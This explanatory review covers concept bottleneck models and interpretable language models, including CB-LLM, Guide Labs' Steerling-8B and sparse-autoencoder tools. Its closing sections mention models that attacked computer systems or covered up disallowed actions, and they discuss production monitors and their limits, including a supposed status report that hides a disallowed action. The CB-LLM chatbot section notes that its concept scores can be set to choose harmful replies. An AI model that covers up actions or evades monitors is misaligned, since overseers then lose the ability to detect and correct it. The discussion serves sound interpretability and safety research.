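They also argue that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of K, the total number of concepts. Suppose each level contains r times as many concepts as the one before, and the probability of having to go to a given level shrinks by a factor γ each time. The expected number of checks is then at most proportional to

1 + rγ + (rγ)² + …

with one term per level. The number of levels grows with log K. If rγ = 1, every term is 1, so the sum also grows with log K. If rγ is smaller, the sum stays below a fixed limit, and if it is larger, the sum grows as a power of K.

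When levels double in size, logarithmic growth requires γ = 0.5. Chen and colleagues estimate γ at 0.96 on the bird data, from a curve that fits only moderately well. This estimate does not support the logarithmic claim under either reading of γ. If γ is the decay from one level to the next, the formula implies that the number of checks grows as about K^0.95, almost as fast as checking every concept. If γ is the decay from one concept to the next, a misclassified bird would need about 27 checks on average.

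Their result on celebrity portraits is also doubtful. They report nearly perfect accuracy at predicting the label "attractive" after three corrections. They say that the other facial attributes serve as concepts, but their published ranking of 40 concepts puts "attractive" first. If the experiment used that list, the first correction gave the model the label it was supposed to predict.

*ReCAP* (2026) describes another method that acquires concepts one at a time and allows for errors in its concept predictions. It reports shorter, more reliable explanations with no loss of accuracy. It also finds that a correct diagnosis can come with a wrong explanation, which a study that records only final answers would miss.

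### When corrections are wrong, or the model can't use them

Where an expert's mistakes fall matters more than how often they occur. In the robot experiments, the language model and the simulated expert were each right about 80% of the concepts. But the expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections did, while the language model's produced 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes concerned the robots' knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. A team of radiologists could have the same problem if they misjudge the same finding as the model they are correcting.

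Correcting concepts to their true values can lower accuracy if the model has learned to use its concept scores in another way. Skirzyński and colleagues used an image-and-text model to label the robot concepts for training. Correcting all the concepts to their true values then lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they merely rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. They conclude that the model had relied on leakage.

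Correcting a model's concepts can give less accurate predictions if the model was trained on wrong concept labels. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped some of the concept labels in the bird data before training. Correcting every concept gave 99.8% accuracy with clean labels, 98.4% with 10% of them flipped and 53.1% with 40% flipped. When the researchers deliberately entered a few wrong corrections, models trained on flipped labels lost much more accuracy than models trained on clean labels, which lost little.

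A model could instead ask for help only when the person is likely to do better. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a "defer" option to each concept and to the final answer. A wrong prediction costs 1. Asking a person costs λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The cheapest policy is to ask when

model's chance of error > person's chance of error + λ

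If a radiologist misjudges 20% of bone spurs and λ is 0.1, the model should defer to the radiologist only when its own chance of error is above 30%. When λ was below 0.05 and the simulated expert was perfect, the model deferred to the expert on every final answer.

To learn when to ask, the model also needs examples of people's judgements, including their mistakes, alongside the correct values, and few datasets contain these. For the bird concepts, Pugnana and colleagues had to generate the human answers at random, based on how unsure the original online workers had said they were.

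## Language models built with a layer of named concepts

In the email study, about a third of the people who could correct six concepts never changed any. Checking concepts is much harder with a language model, which predicts its output one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred predictions, each a choice among tens of thousands of tokens.

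Language models also have no fixed set of answers for the concepts to account for. A bird's species depends on attributes that fit on one page, but the next word of a text can depend on its topic, its tone, the grammar of the sentence and a name from three pages earlier. Nobody can list all of these influences in advance, so developers give the model a second channel for whatever the named concepts miss. They then have to keep information about the named concepts out of that channel. Users normally raise or lower a concept for a whole passage, which researchers call *steering*, rather than correct single scores.

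### Sorting texts with CB-LLM

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a concept layer to existing language models, in one version for classifying texts and in another for writing them. They build the classifier, CB-LLM, in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each category, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset.
2. A small model compares the embeddings of every text and every concept, and their similarity becomes the text's label for that concept.
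3. A program sets a label to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a category other than the text's own.
4. The language model and a new concept layer train together to reproduce these labels.
5. A sparse weighted sum learns to predict the category from the concept scores, with negative scores set to zero.

Step 2 took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets, which have 560,000 training texts. Having a language model judge the concepts took 8.8 hours for only 1,000 texts per dataset.

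Step 3 is a problem because it uses the article's correct category to set the concept labels. Suppose a news article about a football club's share price belongs to the category "business". If ChatGPT listed "football club" under sport, the program sets that label to zero, even though the article is about a football club. As with the species-wide bird labels, the concept layer partly learns to recognise the category.

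| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without step 3 | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with step 3 | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Language-model labels, 1,000 texts | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Ordinary model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

CB-LLM matches the ordinary model only with step 3. Sun and colleagues write that even without step 3, CB-LLM clearly beats the model trained on language-model labels, but their figures show this only for news. The accuracy figures don't show whether step 3 helps by removing mistaken labels or by adding information about the category.

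Online workers also rated how well the texts that scored highest on a concept fitted its name. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the model trained on language-model labels. This is good evidence that the names fit the clearest cases. But the workers wouldn't notice if the "football club" score stayed low on business news about clubs, because they saw only the highest-scoring texts.

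Sun and colleagues also removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, so that it would judge restaurants by quality rather than price. This changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive, and according to a separate language model, 79% of those reviews described something as overpriced. The predictions evidently depended on the concept. But with 98.1% accuracy on 38,000 test reviews, the model had made only about 740 errors, so most of the changes must have turned correct predictions into wrong ones, according to the dataset's labels. That is acceptable to a user who wants a different standard from the one in the labels.

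### Writing text under a named concept

In the version that writes text, Sun and colleagues put the concept layer just before the last step of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The last step receives the concept scores and a set of unnamed values, and scores every possible next token. Without further measures, it could compute the token scores from the unnamed values alone.

To prevent this, the researchers train a small linear classifier alongside the model. The classifier learns to predict the concept from the unnamed values, while those values learn to make its predictions uniform. If it can still tell sport from business, training changes the values until it can't. The full training loss is

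loss = concept error + token error + classifier error − uncertainty of the classifier + penalty on large weights

The classifier's own error adjusts only the classifier, and the uncertainty term adjusts the unnamed values. After training, the researchers discard the classifier.

They tested steering by setting one concept's score to 100 and the others to 0, generating 100 tokens without a prompt, and having another classifier check whether the text belonged to the chosen category.

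| Dataset | Categories | Steering success with the extra classifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% |

The classifier makes a large difference, but it also seems to reduce fluency somewhat on film reviews, where perplexity rose from 59 to 116. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and lower usually means more fluent. On Yelp reviews, perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary model trained on the same texts. Sun and colleagues consider such differences small, because garbled text can reach about 500.

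These tests used only the datasets' own 2 to 14 categories as concepts, far fewer than a general-purpose model would need. The safeguard's linear classifier also can't detect information that no weighted sum can extract, such as an exclusive-or. Setting the "sport" score to 100, an extreme value, succeeded in showing that the score can control the text, but not how much the score contributes when it isn't altered.

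The researchers also built a chatbot with four concepts: harmless request, harmful request, harmless reply and harmful reply. It recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy and gave the chosen type of reply 91% of the time. The 9% failure rate matters if choosing the harmless reply is supposed to be a safeguard, and anyone with access to the concept scores can also choose the harmful reply.

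### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs, an American company, trains language models with a concept layer from the start. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights. In June it opened Clarity, a platform that runs on a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions. Plant and Guo (2026) describe Clarity in *Introducing Clarity* as a research preview available by invitation. Guide Labs says users can see the concepts behind an output.

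The details are in a technical report by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company ran all the tests described here itself. To get concept labels for its training texts, it proceeded in three stages:

1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model attached 10 to 15 tags to each.
2. It grouped the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters. A language model judged which clusters were coherent and named them, and the company merged near-duplicates.
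3. It trained a smaller model to assign the resulting labels to any passage, and ran that model on 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, which can be as broad as politics or as narrow as counting ranked-choice ballots. About 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and 8 concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

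A language model rated the third stage's labels on new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Human raters on similar samples tended to score about 0.4 higher. In a separate study, people saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages. They judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept and 17% to be incoherent or noisy. When they later rated possible names without knowing the source, the machine-written names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Names of different but related concepts scored 2.72 or less.

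The names therefore describe the labelled passages reasonably well. The raters saw words from the passages rather than anything from the model, so their ratings don't establish that the finished language model's scores track the same concepts.

The labels also apply to whole passages, while the model needs a score at each token. Training combines the token scores p₁, p₂ and so on into the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage:

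1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 at two tokens combine to give the passage a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Only this combined score has to be right, so the model can assign the concept to the wrong word.

### What passes through the concepts

Just before choosing a token, Steerling has a list of internal values, h. The concept layer splits it into three parts:

h = named part + discovered part + remainder

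The named part is the sum of the labelled concepts' learned vectors, each multiplied by its concept's score. The discovered part is the same kind of sum over about 101,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels, three times the number of named ones. The remainder is the rest of h. A token's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so it splits exactly into contributions from the three parts.

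The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as h minus the other two parts, and it would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. With the remainder included, the last step receives the same h as it would without a concept layer, so the layer is not a bottleneck in the strict sense.

Madsen and colleagues report that the named and discovered concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs, which leaves 12.4% for the remainder. A user can't tell from this combined figure how much of an answer the 33,732 named concepts explain. Suppose the named concepts add 6 to one token's score, the discovered concepts add 1 and the remainder adds 1. For another token, the named concepts add 1, the discovered concepts add 6 and the remainder adds 1. The combined share is 7/8, or 87.5%, for both tokens, but the named concepts contribute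 most of the score only for the first.

Training includes several measures to keep the parts separate and the remainder small:

- The discovered part learns to reproduce what the correct named concepts leave over.
- A penalty discourages linear correlation between the named and discovered parts.
- Training randomly removes the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model relies on it less.
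- Early in training, the correct concept labels replace the predicted scores, which limits leakage. By the end, the model uses only its own predictions.

Removing the remainder would raise the share to 100%, but doing so in a smaller trial reduced performance too much. The company limited each token to its 32 strongest named concepts and 128 strongest discovered ones, but checking a hundred-token answer completely could still mean reviewing 16,000 contributions.

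A language model tested the names by comparing each sampled concept's name with the tokens its vector promotes most. The average match was 3.77 out of 5. Instruction training raised both this match and the concepts' share of the output, but Madsen and colleagues say it also increased the overlap between named and discovered concepts. Clarity runs on the instruction-trained version.

### The cost in performance

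Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer, using widely varying amounts of computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer lowers performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of the model's size. This is partly because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the model grows. The layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights, 4% of Steerling, and, they project, less than 1% of the largest models.

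They also report that larger training runs made the concepts easier to detect and better matched to their names. Steerling roughly fits this trend, although its 87.6% was below the 91.5% they forecast from the smaller models.

The table compares Steerling with other models of similar size. The computation figures come from Guide Labs' web summary of the report (2026). The scores are averages over seven tests before instruction training and six after it.

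| Model | Training computation | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs says Steerling comes within about 10% of these models on average and beats those with comparable training budgets. It does beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but not LLaDA, which is arguably the closest comparison because it also learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. LLaDA was 10 points ahead of Steerling before instruction training and 21 points ahead after it.

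The models also differ in data and training, so the concept layer may not be the cause of that gap. Madsen and colleagues trace some of Steerling's early weaknesses to hiding too many tokens and using too little mathematics and code. The clearest way to measure how much the layer reduces performance at this size would be to train a second eight-billion-weight model on the same data without it.

### Turning one concept up or down

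Building a concept into the model did not automatically make the concept controllable. Late in the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer Steerling towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
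| Steering, before special training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after special training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering produced more of the concept than a prompt did, but worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They attribute this to the absence of such steering in the model's training. They then trained the model on 400 million tokens with word-by-word concept labels, rewarding it for activating the concept and using words that express it. The scores for concept presence and text quality both improved, but text quality was still well below what prompting had achieved.

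This test doesn't check the contributions that users see. Those come from the final sum, whereas steering adds the concept's vector to the internal values in earlier layers, and the rest of the network then processes the change.

Suppressing a concept can also have side effects. When the researchers subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing", tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because they had negative weights in that vector. The researchers now reduce the likelihood of only the tokens that the concept favours. This prevents the increases, but suppressing a token such as "journal" may also weaken a concept about science that uses it. Ratings for one concept and overall quality wouldn't reveal this.

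### Names added after training

Most researchers who study features in language models apply sparse autoencoders to a finished model and name the features afterwards. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with 16,384 features for each of its 26 layers, or about 426,000 in all. A language model writes an explanation of each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.

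Li and colleagues warn that the features don't inherently match human concepts and that explanations based on them are not robust. For example, a feature may be named "bank interest" because the texts it responds to most strongly are all about that, even though it responds to any percentage. Their tool lets users search for a concept, inspect the texts behind a feature and try it on new sentences. If the feature doesn't respond as its name suggests, the tool proposes others. Users can then change the feature and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

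The features may also depend more on the autoencoder than on the language model. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features. Random versions did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests, much as the image models worked with random words.

Changing one feature can affect others because later layers build on earlier ones. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) map these dependencies by predicting later features from earlier ones. This takes much less computation than changing features one by one, but they caution that the map doesn't give the precise effect of each change. A developer still has to suppress a feature to measure what else changes.

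Steerling avoids some of these problems for its named concepts, because their names are chosen in advance and every training run can use the same list. But three-quarters of its concepts are discovered, and somebody would have to name those afterwards, with the usual risk of misnaming them.

### Reading the largest models

Anthropic long aimed to break neural networks down into understandable components and explain how these work together, but fully explaining a model's mechanisms proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

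Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Investigators also need to explain incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with its own internal values, using what the company calls natural language autoencoders. Anthropic now bases monitors that it runs in production on such tools, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A related method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers also gives some unreliable results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved this method, partly by discarding groups of internal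 values that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words.

A translation can describe something that nobody thought to include in a fixed set of concepts. But like a probe, it may correctly describe information that the model doesn't use. A reader also can't get a new answer by correcting a mistake in the translation, as the radiologist could by correcting a bone spur score.

The main argument for building concepts in from the start is that their names exist before training, their vectors contribute directly to the output, and developers can compare the same concept across versions of a model. If Guide Labs' projection is right, the layer would add relatively few weights to the largest models. So far the company has shown this only up to eight billion weights, and a developer of a larger model would have to commit to the layer before an expensive training run.

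The concept layer would also have to cover what safety teams are looking for. Steerling's concept layer comes after the main network, so any reasoning in the earlier layers is as opaque as in an ordinary model. Its labels describe passages of text, and only 8 of the 33,732 concern alignment. If a model wrote a routine status report to cover up a disallowed action, the topic labels could correctly mark the text as a status report without revealing the cover-up. Detecting the cover-up would require labelled examples of cover-ups, or a discovered concept that somebody had examined and named correctly.
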